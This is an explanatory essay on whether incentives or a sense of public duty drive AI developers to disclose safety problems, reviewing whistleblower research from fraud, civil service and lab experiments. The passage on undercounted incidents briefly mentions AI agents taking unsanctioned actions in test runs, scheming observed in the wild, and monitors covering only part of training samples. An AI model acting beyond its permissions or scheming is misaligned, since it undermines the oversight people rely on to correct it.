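# Do AI developers' incentives and views of their role predict whether they disclose safety problems?

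## What is being predicted, and the rival predictions

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build advanced AI models and test them for danger, so their staff are usually the first to learn of safety problems and often the first to learn of incidents. A safety problem is a known weakness in a model, a safeguard or a company's practice that could lead to harm. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, escaped its limits or came close to doing either. Disclosure means telling someone who did not know, whether a manager, a regulator, an affected business or the public. The law requires some disclosure and leaves the rest to the people and companies involved.

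One common explanation for whether people disclose safety problems is incentives, meaning what a person or company gains or loses by telling. Another is role framing, which is how people describe what their job is for and whom they answer to. The best policy depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. If fear of dismissal keeps engineers quiet, legal protection and rewards should help. If disclosure depends on whether engineers feel answerable to strangers, hiring and company culture matter more, and a cash reward might do little. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, found that the best way to treat tip-offs depends on which theory of whistleblowers' motives one accepts.

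No known study measures both how a group of AI lab staff view their role and which safety problems they disclose. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from other industries, surveys and a handful of well-documented episodes.

### What insiders know

Frontier developers know the most about what their models can do and how they might fail, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's governor had requested. Outsiders can question a released model, but they cannot read the logs of failed tests, watch a model that only the company's staff use, or see which warnings a manager set aside. Developers publish little of this information. They published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in one index, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots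 lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, internal data over about 11 weeks. METR also read the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could share.

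Tobacco is the usual cautionary example of where such a gap can lead. Cigarette makers paid for public statements stressing doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. Bommasani and colleagues recount this history but decline to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

### Four acts that share a name

People use "disclosure" for at least four different acts, and a different person carries the risk in each.

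An internal report is a concern that someone raises inside the company, with a manager, a safety committee or a hotline. It is usually the easiest step and often comes first. Regulators have limited staff and want strong evidence, which an employee may take months to gather, while a compliance department will act on much less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* adds that an employee who cares about the damage may not want to wait while it grows. However, internal reports don't inform the public, and the people who receive them may have a conflict of interest. OpenAI's internal channel, for example, runs through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out.

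A report to a regulator or an outside evaluator (an independent organisation, such as METR, that examines a company's models or incidents) sends information outside the company. Whether the law protects the employee depends heavily on who receives the report and what it contains. LawAI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that California's general whistleblower statute covers employees who report a breach of law to a government agency or internally, but not those who report a grave danger that breaks no law. Protection for talking to an evaluator is even less clear. Sometimes the company itself gives an evaluator access, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did in a pilot assessment that METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). At other times the company and the employee dispute what the employee had permission to say, as in OpenAI's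 dismissal of three safety staff in the autumn of 2026, which KJZZ covered in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Executives decide what a company says publicly, usually with lawyers involved. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the public learns about developers' practices mostly from the developers' own disclosures, whether voluntary or required, and rarely from employees. The company also chooses the wording and the date. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's AI incidents, stresses that whoever operates an AI agent also controls the record of what it did, how that record is labeled and when it is released.

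A company may also confirm a safety problem after the press has the story. By then it can no longer keep the problem secret and can only admit it, deny it or decline to comment. Confirmation may still add detail or settle a dispute, but it is very weak evidence of willingness to disclose. Counting it alongside unprompted statements will make companies look more forthcoming than they were.

A single episode can contain all four, and who was candid can differ from one to the next. For example, an engineer may promptly report a problem to a manager who does nothing, and the company may then stay silent until a reporter calls.

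### Incentives and roles

An employee's incentives include salary, unvested shares, the prospect of another job in a small industry, and the threat of a lawsuit under a confidentiality agreement. LawAI notes that such an agreement can deter people even if a court might not enforce it. Executives have more equity at stake and more to lose personally if a scandal breaks, but they also control the company's account of events. A company weighs fines, lawsuits, and how customers and rivals will react. Candour also has benefits, because regulators may be more sympathetic next time to a company known for telling them the truth.

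Developers' views of their role fall into two broad kinds. Under a self-interested framing, the job serves one's own career or wealth, or the company's commercial success. Under a public-serving framing, the job carries a duty to people outside the company. The two can conflict within one person, and Arce's *Corporate Virtue* builds a game-theoretic model of whistleblowing around that conflict between individual and organisational values. A company has no view of its role apart from the people who run it, so its charter, published policies and leaders' statements have to stand in for one. These are partly addressed to audiences such as investors and recruits, which makes them weaker evidence than a private remark.

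Real statements are often hard to classify. When METR complained about the redactions, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the withheld details were commercially sensitive and also risked showing other developers how to go faster. He defended the same redactions with one reason that protects the company and another that protects the public.

### A rule for deciding whether to speak

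A simple rule makes it easier to see how the two explanations interact. A person reports when:

> (chance it helps × value of the harm avoided) + felt duty + reward > chance of retaliation × loss

Retaliation is punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, lost equity or legal threats. Felt duty is the weight a person puts on reporting for its own sake. The value of the harm avoided means its value to the person deciding whether to report, which may be a tiny fraction of its value to society. This gap between private and social incentives is the central result of the formal model in *Whistle Blowing*, a paper on American reward law.

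Suppose an engineer finds a flaw in a safeguard. Every figure here is invented, and conscience is given a price only so that it can be compared with the other factors.

| Invented case | In favour of reporting | Against reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% × \$3m = \$300,000 | 30% × \$2m = \$600,000 | Silence |
| Add a felt duty worth \$400,000 | \$700,000 | \$600,000 | Report |
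| No felt duty, but cut the chance of retaliation to 10% | \$300,000 | 10% × \$2m = \$200,000 | Report |

An engineer might report a safety problem out of conscience, or because a good employment lawyer makes reporting less risky, and someone who sees only the report cannot tell which. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to compare people who view their role differently but face the same risks from reporting, or the same people before and after those risks change. AI companies offer few clean comparisons of either kind, partly because a company that hires public-spirited people may also punish dissent less.

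One weakness of the rule is that it treats duty as just another factor to weigh, so a large enough threat always outweighs it. Some people may not consider silence about a serious danger an option, just as most people do not weigh the gains and risks before deciding not to steal. Changing their incentives would affect how they report (for example, anonymously or after resigning) but have little effect on whether they do.

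### Four predictions

One prediction is that **incentives decide** whether developers disclose safety problems. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024) builds on the economist Gary Becker's account of crime as a rational choice, and argues that good whistleblower laws work because they leave people better off reporting wrongdoing than going along with it. If that is right, disclosure should change when rewards, protections or penalties change, and people with the same incentives should behave alike whatever they believe about their role.

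Company-level evidence gives the prediction some support. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers conclude that a harm tends to enter the filings once it threatens the company's finances. But this is an easy test for the prediction to pass. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would want to know, so the filings were always likely to focus on financial risks, and they are poor evidence of what the same companies might volunteer elsewhere.

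**Seeing one's role as serving the public raises disclosure.** Among people with similar equity and legal risk, those who feel they owe something to outsiders should disclose safety problems more often and be more willing to use routes that carry more personal risk. If the difference disappears once researchers account for pay and job security, that would count against this prediction.

**A public-serving framing lowers outside disclosure when people believe their company must succeed, or that staying gives them influence.** This follows from the rule. In the earlier example, felt duty raised the engineer's case for speaking to \$700,000, against \$600,000 for silence. Suppose the engineer also thinks there is a 20% chance that going public would set the company back and help a more reckless rival, and counts that as a \$1m loss to the world. The case for silence rises to \$800,000, and the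 engineer stays silent for reasons that feel entirely public-spirited. Fear of losing influence inside the company has the same effect. If this prediction is right, there should be many internal reports but few external ones.

People do express something like this belief. A list of criticisms of Anthropic that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That doesn't show whether the belief keeps anyone from reporting problems. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that worry about harming the organisation had deterred only 2 of their 30 whistleblowers. But all 30 eventually reported, so the sample could not include anyone who stayed silent out of loyalty to the mission.

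**Legal duties and the chance of being found out outweigh both.** This overlaps with the first prediction, since a fine is also an incentive, but here the pressure comes from outside the company. If it holds, companies with different cultures and pay schemes should disclose similar things once they face the same reporting law or the same risk of exposure. Suppose telling the truth now would cost a company \$50m, and being caught later would cost \$200m (again, invented figures). Secrecy is cheaper on average only while the chance of exposure is below 25%. Logs in a victim's own systems, a curious journalist or an evaluator with access can raise the chance above that, which makes disclosure the cheaper choice even if no one at the company has become more honest.

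### The silence nobody sees

All four predictions concern whether developers choose to disclose a problem, but the record consists almost entirely of problems that were disclosed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel that incidents pass through before they reach a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. A missing incident may have dropped out at any of these stages, and only the last involves a decision to keep quiet about a known incident.

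Safety problems often go undetected in the early stages. Lemieux and Abouzeid list several known undercounts from 2026, including that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two cases it reported, and that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. The research laboratory Transluce then used public traces to find agent activity two months older than any incident a company had disclosed. A company can be silent because it doesn't know about a problem, so these gaps don't prove concealment. A researcher who codes every gap as a choice will get the wrong answer.

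Outsiders can seldom correct the record. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing what they see. Nobody can estimate the true rate of such behaviour without the companies' internal monitoring data. As a result, a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes what it finds will appear to have more of them than one that does neither. A list of disclosed incidents also lacks a denominator. A better record would include one, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

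Motives are also hard to establish. Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of their whistleblowers had acted partly for moral reasons, but they acknowledge that whistleblowers have reason to claim such motives because altruism improves their reputation. They tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. Executives have the same incentive and larger communications budgets, and a company that has just fired someone has good reason to disparage that person's motives. Statements that people made in private, before they knew how events would turn out, deserve more weight than explanations they offered afterwards, as do choices that went against the speaker's own interests.

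## Rewards, equity and retaliation in other industries

Researchers can rarely observe a whistleblower's motives, so economists have used records of pay, share grants and dismissals, along with laboratory games, to test whether people report more when they are better rewarded for it or stand to lose less. Most of this work concerns financial fraud.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The frauds are "alleged" because almost all the lawsuits settled without an admission of guilt. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light, and their conclusions sometimes differed from the popular account. For example, they credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*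 rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower. Managers and boards revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. Employees revealed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, more than auditors, short sellers or the securities regulator did.

Employees revealed a much larger share of frauds where they could be paid for it. The False Claims Act lets a person who reports fraud against the US government sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health care fraud is more likely to qualify because the government pays for a large share of health care. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41%) but only 19 of the 135 frauds elsewhere (14%). Three settled suits in the sample paid an average of \$46.7 million.

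The 41% figure rests on seven cases, and if two of them had gone the other way, it would have been 29%. Dyck and colleagues also credit one executive, Donald McLendon, with exposing both Columbia/HCA and Olsten, so the seven cases probably don't represent seven separate decisions. The sample also includes only frauds that somebody caught.

Health care differs from other industries in its rewards, but its staff may also report fraud because they feel a duty to patients. A test of incentives needs to rule out this public-serving view of their role as the explanation. The researchers tried to do so by checking whether employees in regulated industries generally expose more fraud, and found no sign that they do. But their regulated group combines hospitals with banks, transport firms and power companies, so the check might miss a sense of duty specific to medicine.

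Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, avoided that comparison by studying appeals-court decisions that increased the financial incentives under the False Claims Act. They found that whistleblowers filed more lawsuits after the decisions. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, which suggests that the extra claims had substance. A court ruling can change what a nurse or an accountant stands to gain, but it is unlikely to change how they see their job. The study is therefore better evidence for the effect of money than the health care figures, although it covers only frauds that cost the government money.

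### What reporting costs

In more than a third of the 27 employee cases that Dyck and colleagues examined in detail, the whistleblower hid their name. Of those who were named, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, said he would not blow the whistle again. Even the large rewards took 5 to 10 years to arrive.

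Employees also had motives besides conscience and money. In about a third of cases, the employee seems to have wanted to avoid liability for the fraud. Others had sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired them for raising the problem internally or whether they exposed the company because it had fired them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened employees' protection against dismissal for reporting fraud, but it had little measurable effect on reporting. Before the law, employees revealed 21 of the 114 frauds exposed by someone other than management (18%). Afterwards they revealed 5 of 38 (13%). The later sample is too small to show that reporting fell, but there is no sign that it rose. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is little comfort to someone whose colleagues shun them and whose career has stalled, and no comfort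 if the company goes bankrupt.

Auditors' share of the detected frauds changed more over the same period, rising from 6% to 24%, after new rules gave them more responsibility for finding fraud and the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, made them more afraid of liability. This partly supports the prediction that legal duties drive disclosure, though too many rules changed at once for anyone to separate their effects. Auditors had no commercial reason to speak up, since half of those who exposed a client's fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% when someone else exposed it.

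Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied whether employees report more when losing their job in retaliation would hurt them less. They used large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income people lose when they lose a job. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not all unfounded. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

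A seminar version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that fully protected whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9%. This figure is an extrapolation because higher benefits replace only part of a lost wage and no employee in the data had complete protection. But the design comes close to a comparison seldom available at AI companies, in which the risk of reporting changes while people's view of their role stays the same.

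One possible reason that unemployment benefits worked when Sarbanes-Oxley apparently did not is that benefits are more certain. An employee who relies on a law against retaliation may have to prove why the company fired them, perhaps years later, while benefits can help with next month's rent. The two studies also measured different things, and a safety complaint is a much smaller step than exposing an accounting fraud at a large company.

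### Equity that loses value when people talk

Companies can also give employees a financial reason to stay silent by granting them stock options. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth exercising only while the market price is higher. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. Suppose an accountant holds options to buy 10,000 shares at \$90 each when the shares trade at \$100. Exercising the options and selling the shares would make \$100,000. After a 20% fall to \$80, it would make nothing, whereas a colleague who owned ordinary shares would lose a fifth of their value.

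Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for signs that companies use options this way. They found that companies granted ordinary employees more options while misreporting their finances than they did in other years, and more than comparable companies did. Among companies that misreported, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid a whistleblowing allegation. The data covered 663 companies that faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, and the increase in options was about 14%, according to Fortune (2017).

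This is the most direct evidence that giving employees equity can keep them quiet, but it doesn't prove it. A company whose share price is inflated may pay staff in options just because staff want them. Employees who are happy to be paid in options may also trust their managers more and suspect less. And an absence of allegations could mean either that employees kept quiet or that they never knew of any wrongdoing. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, called its evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects.

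*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a conference paper, presents arguments for and against the idea that equity encourages disclosure. The argument for it is that shareholders gain in the long run if someone stops a fraud before it grows, so executives who own stock should want it stopped. Dyck and colleagues tested a version of this idea by counting employees at companies where employees had large option holdings among the investors with a financial reason to expose fraud, and found no support for it. However, their threshold for a large holding was an average of \$6,699 per employee, which would be a trivial sum to many AI researchers.

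When employees can sell their shares probably matters as much as how many they hold. An employee who can sell next month gains if a problem stays hidden until then. One who has to hold for five years has more reason to want it fixed, though perhaps through an internal report that never reaches investors.

### Can payment weaken a moral motive?

The simple rule for deciding whether to speak adds the reward to a person's sense of duty as if neither affected the other. Economists and psychologists have long worried that paying people to do the right thing can weaken their moral reasons for doing it, an effect called crowding out. Someone who would have reported a problem without pay may feel that money turns a public service into a sale, or may expect others to see it that way.

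In the earlier example, a felt duty worth \$400,000 raised the value of reporting to the engineer to \$700,000, compared with \$600,000 for silence. If a \$100,000 reward cut that felt duty to \$150,000, the value of reporting would fall to \$550,000 and the engineer would stay silent. A large enough reward would still lead the engineer to report, so crowding out is mostly a danger when payments are small compared with the motives they displace.

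In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) compared rewards with legal duties, penalties for staying silent and protection from retaliation. They asked people how they would respond to hypothetical situations, and found that offering money would reduce reporting in some cases. They also discuss a "holier-than-thou effect", people's tendency to think themselves more principled than others. This is a problem for studies of this kind, because participants can say they would act on principle without having to do so.

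*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports an experiment in which 471 participants played for small sums of real money. Most were divided into three-person "firms" with a manager and two employees. The manager could break the rules to double a fund that the whole firm shared, at a cost of \$1 to each of six other participants who played the public. Employees decided in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee \$2.50 and the manager \$7. In some sessions the whistleblower also received \$5, which more than covered the cost of reporting.

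The researchers also varied, from session to session, whether the public knew that the manager's conduct would cost them money, and whether members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table gives the share of employees who were willing to report.

| Did the public know of its loss? | Could it judge the whistleblower? | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
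| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four situations. The prospect of being judged by strangers made employees less willing to report when the public did not know it was losing money, presumably because they expected to look like snitches. It made them much more willing when the public did know and a reward was offered. Butler and colleagues therefore found no evidence that payment makes public approval less motivating.

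In the remaining situation, where the public knew of its loss but could not respond, the reward had no effect. The researchers suggest that employees may already have had stronger moral reasons to report there, which the payment crowded out, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Each cell of the table contains only about 20 to 35 decisions. Few managers broke the rules, and a whistleblower's decision took effect in only 3 of the 103 firms, so nearly all the choices were about situations that never arose.

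The best evidence that payment can backfire comes from *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2022), an experiment with 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education at 151 schools. Interviewers phoned the employees and asked, in confidence, which of their colleagues had been absent. Fiorin randomly offered some of them money for each absence they reported. He also told some that the ministry might see their answers, with examples of the penalties a colleague could face, and promised others that the ministry would never see their answers.

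When colleagues might be punished, 15.2% of school employees reported an absence if they were offered no payment, but only 10.4% did if they were offered one. When reports could not hurt anyone, payment raised reporting from 6.4% to 12.1%. Employees were therefore less willing to take money for reporting if it could get a colleague into trouble. In later interviews, 58% approved of unpaid reporting and 69% had reservations about paid reporting. Payments reduced reporting only in schools where most staff disapproved of paying for reports.

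The unpaid employees were also more than twice as likely to report when their answers could have consequences. Many of those who thought reporting was right said they felt personally responsible for fighting absenteeism and corruption. This is some of the clearest evidence in these studies that people will report out of duty, and partly because they expect someone to act.

Fiorin and Butler and colleagues may both be right. The Afghan employees were informing on people they worked with every day, often in small communities, while the American students were reporting an anonymous manager in a game. The Afghan payments were worth a few hours' work, and Fiorin accepts that larger ones might have raised reporting. Spagnolo and Nyreröd's review, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, calls the evidence on American reward programmes "rather encouraging", though Spagnolo also worked on the student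 experiment. The evidence gives little reason to expect a multimillion-dollar reward to reduce reporting of fraud by executives, but it is more doubtful whether a small bonus for naming a colleague would help.

Protecting whistleblowers also has side effects. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) cites both experiments as evidence on crowding out, then describes a laboratory game that tests protection instead of rewards. A manager could embezzle money from a third party, and an employee could report it. The manager then decided how much to entrust to that employee in a second game, where trust could benefit them both. Some employees could report anonymously, some had immunity from financial punishment, and some had both.

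Protected employees reported more embezzlement, and managers embezzled less. But employees also made more false reports, and when they had both protections, managers became less willing to cooperate with them. Wallmeier's explanation for the drop in cooperation is that employees who see embezzlement and say nothing show loyalty to their manager. If protection stops the embezzlement, employees lose this chance to prove their loyalty, and managers trust everyone a little less. On this account, ambitious employees have a reason to keep quiet besides the fear of being fired.

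### What carries over to AI companies

The evidence on equity needs the least adjustment to apply to AI developers, because employees with equity can gain from silence whether or not anyone has broken a law. An AI researcher whose wealth is mostly in company shares loses money from any disclosure that lowers the company's value. A company can also make equity conditional on silence by contract, as OpenAI's exit terms once did. But while exposing an accounting fraud corrects numbers that investors rely on, a weakness in a model's safeguards may not worry them at all. Equity should therefore discourage disclosure most when a safety problem would delay a product or drive away customers, and least when the harm would fall on third parties.

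Evidence on retaliation is harder to apply to AI. Workplace safety complaints resemble AI safety reports more closely than reports of accounting fraud do, since both concern harm that may still be preventable. However, workers who complain about a dangerous machine are often protecting themselves, and they have a regulator who can inspect it. Unemployment benefits would also make little difference to most AI researchers. Beri and Baker mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several OpenAI staff signing bonuses of \$100 million. People on such pay can afford a year without work, but they have far more to lose if other companies refuse to hire them, and the AI industry is small enough for other employers to find out.

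Like the auditors who lost their clients, outside evaluators can lose access to a company's models by writing a harsh report, because the company decides whether they may come back unless a law requires access. The auditors exposed more fraud after their legal responsibilities grew, even though the researchers still found no evidence that candour brought them new business.

Rewards are the hardest to carry over, because the American programmes pay whistleblowers out of money that the government recovers. Beri and Baker propose an AI whistleblower office that would do the same. They suggest paying more than the 10% to 30% of penalties that the US securities regulator offers, since AI staff may be giving up very well-paid careers. But research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan, described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, suggests that very large rewards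 can discourage reports.

Leaving aside any felt duty, reporting was worth \$300,000 less to the invented engineer than silence. Suppose the office pays 30% of any fine, and the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a report will lead to one. The fine would have to exceed \$10 million to make reporting worth more than silence, or \$100 million if the chance were 1%. Such low chances are realistic. The securities regulator received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, though many of those tips were presumably weak.

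All of this assumes that the company has broken a law. Billing the government for treatment that no patient received is plainly illegal, and the overcharge can be measured in dollars. Beri and Baker acknowledge that breaches of AI rules may be much less clear, since an employee may struggle to tell whether a system counts as high-risk before its release. They suggest that the office should advise people who are unsure. But many AI safety problems break no law, so there would be no fine from which to pay a reward. A government could instead pay a flat bounty for useful warnings, but officials would have to decide which warnings deserved payment without a court judgment or a recovered sum to guide them.

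## Does a sense of public duty make people report?

Fiorin's experiment in Afghan schools suggested that some people report out of duty. Other researchers have tested whether this is true more generally by surveying people who saw wrongdoing and by running experiments that try to change what people care about. The surveys cover real decisions, but it is hard to tell from them why people reported or stayed silent. Experiments can identify causes, though in most of these the participants had nothing to lose.

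### Federal employees who saw wrongdoing

*Whistle Blowers in the Federal Civil Service* (Brewer and Selden, 1998) found that concern for the public interest motivated federal whistleblowers. The study tested the theory of public service motivation, which holds that a wish to serve the public drives some government employees. It used data from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency that surveys civil servants about misconduct they have seen. The whistleblowers were also high performers who were committed to their jobs and satisfied with them. High performers may have less to fear from an angry manager, which makes it harder to tell how much of their reporting was due to public duty.

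*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analysed the Board's 2010 survey, which 42,020 employees answered. Of these, 3,770 said they had seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in their agency in the past year. Of that group, 1,764 told someone who could act on it, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a journalist, and 1,312 told nobody. The researchers left out most of the rest because those employees had told only friends, relatives or co-workers.

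They then used 14 measures, including job satisfaction, fear of reprisal and opinions of the agency, to compare the employees who reported with those who stayed silent. The best predictor of reporting was concern for others, which they measured by agreement with statements such as "Making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements". Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, with the other measures held constant. Each extra point of loyalty, on a four-point scale, multiplied the odds by 0.88.

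These effects are modest. Among the employees in the comparison, 57% reported, or odds of about 1.34 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.32 gives 1.77 to 1, or a 64% chance of reporting. An extra point of loyalty lowers the chance from 57% to 54%.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. The employees answered after deciding whether to report, and they knew that the survey covered whistleblowing. Someone who has reported a manager may come to see themselves as public-spirited, and someone who kept quiet may explain their silence as loyalty. One statement on the concern scale is about standing up for other people's rights at the risk of ridicule, which almost describes whistleblowing, so whistleblowers' agreement with it may account for some of the correlation.

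Dungan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of hindsight in a second study of 150 American workers. The workers first answered questions about values, with no mention of whistleblowing, and then said how likely they would be to report a colleague or manager. Of the 14 measures, only concern for others and loyalty predicted their answers. Yet the workers rated protection from reprisal and fear of reprisal among the most important influences on whether someone would report, and put concern for others ninth. The study avoided hindsight by asking about imagined wrongdoing, so it did not measure real decisions to report.

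In the federal data, neither fear of reprisal nor the importance of bonuses and promotion predicted actual reporting, which seems to count against incentives. But fear may still have affected reporting, because other measures may partly reflect it. Employees who cared more about anonymity and protection reported less, with each point multiplying the odds of reporting by 0.85. The loyalty scale includes worry about damaging relationships with co-workers, which is partly a fear of social punishment. The fear questions also asked about wrongdoing that an employee might see tomorrow. Anyone who had suffered for reporting last year would probably be more afraid when they answered, and this would hide some of the deterrent effect.

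Most of the wrongdoing was also unlike an AI safety problem. About 60% of it was waste, such as badly managed programmes, and only 4% was a danger to public health or safety.

### When reporting is part of the job

A person can feel a duty to report, or have one written into their job description. The two often go together, but internal auditors, whose employers pay them to look for wrongdoing, have a written duty whether or not they feel one.

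In *Who Blows the Whistle and Why?*, Miceli, Near and Schwenk (1991) surveyed 653 directors of internal auditing who had seen what they believed was wrongdoing. Even in a profession built around finding misconduct, directors were less likely to report it when they did not feel compelled to, either morally or by their role. They were also less likely to report in highly bureaucratic organisations, or when they rated their own job performance as below average.

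The auditors were more likely to report wrongdoing outside the organisation when they thought it had harmed the public or their co-workers. This is some of the more direct evidence that concern for outsiders affects where people report, though it comes from the auditors' own accounts. They also reported externally more often in highly regulated organisations, where an official is more likely to be ready to listen.

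A written duty can raise reporting without changing anyone's values. In the invented example of the engineer who finds a flaw in a safeguard, reporting was worth \$300,000 and silence \$600,000. Suppose the engineer's contract requires reporting such flaws to a safety committee, and the engineer sees a 35% chance of being caught staying silent and losing \$1 million. Avoiding that risk is worth \$350,000, which raises the value of reporting to \$650,000, so the engineer now reports. Colleagues may also resent the report less, because they know the job requires it.

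Job titles are poor evidence of motive. An AI company's safety team may report more problems than its sales staff because the team's members care more about the public, know more about the problems, or face more blame for missing one. A written duty to report usually specifies who should receive the report. An auditor, for example, may be required to inform only the management or the board.

### Experiments with fairness and loyalty

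Fairness means treating everyone alike, while loyalty means favouring one's own group, so reporting a colleague can be fair but disloyal. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) proposed that people are more likely to blow the whistle when they value fairness more than loyalty.

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, tested this by randomly assigning online workers to write short essays on the importance of either fairness or loyalty. In two of the experiments, participants then said how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing \$1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. In another experiment, participants judged the work of a supposed fellow worker. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

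| Experiment | Participants | After writing about fairness | After writing about loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined offences | 142 | 4.98 | 4.47 |
| Imagined offences, with the essay presented as a separate study | 151 | 4.67 | 4.30 |
| A fellow worker's poor work | 157 | 4.36 | 3.72 |

The researchers assigned the essays at random, so the essays probably caused the differences. The effect persisted when Waytz and colleagues presented the essay and the questions as two separate studies, which makes it less likely that participants were responding to what they guessed the researchers wanted. None of these experiments had a group that wrote about a neutral topic, so we can't tell whether thinking about fairness raised willingness to report or thinking about loyalty lowered it.

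The effect also depended on who had done wrong. In the first experiment, willingness to report a relative averaged 4.44 after the fairness essay and 3.56 after the loyalty essay. For strangers, the averages were almost the same, at 5.48 and 5.37. If colleagues are more like friends than strangers, values might matter more in a close team than in a large, impersonal company.

The experiment on a fellow worker came closest to real reporting. Participants typed out the numbers from 1 to 30 in words and then saw a careless attempt at the same task, supposedly by the previous participant. They said whether the researchers should block this person from future studies and whether the person had broken any rules. Only the first question resembles a report, and participants could answer it without angering a manager or risking their careers. They also answered soon after writing the essay. The result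 shows that a reminder of fairness can change a decision about a stranger when the decision carries no personal risk, but it is much weaker evidence about engineers who could lose their jobs by reporting.

Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to remember a time when they had either reported someone or decided not to. Coders found that fairness had played a part in 44 of the 61 decisions to report but only 4 of the 74 decisions to stay silent. Loyalty had played a part in 14 of the decisions to report and 36 of the decisions to stay silent. However, people were explaining choices they had already made, and some who stayed silent out of fear may have cited loyalty because it is more flattering.

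### Reminding people of their profession

AI staff might act differently depending on whether they see themselves as employees or as guardians of the public. An experiment on bankers suggests that reminding people of their occupation can change their behaviour, though it measured honesty rather than willingness to report others.

For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked some of them seven questions about their jobs and the others about unrelated matters, such as how much television they watched. Each person then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with about \$20 at stake on each toss. The researchers could not tell whether any individual cheated, but honest reports should average about 50% wins.

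Bankers who had answered the unrelated questions reported winning 51.6% of the time, which could easily be luck. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of the time. If they actually won half their tosses, they reported about 16% of their losses as wins. Job questions had no significant effect on 133 employees in other industries. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking weakened honesty. Stöckl (2015) argued in *Dishonest or professional behavior?* that the same data allow another interpretation.

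Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia. Inverse reported that thinking about banking did not lead to significant dishonesty in these groups. Rahwan and colleagues advised policymakers to be cautious about applying the original finding to other populations.

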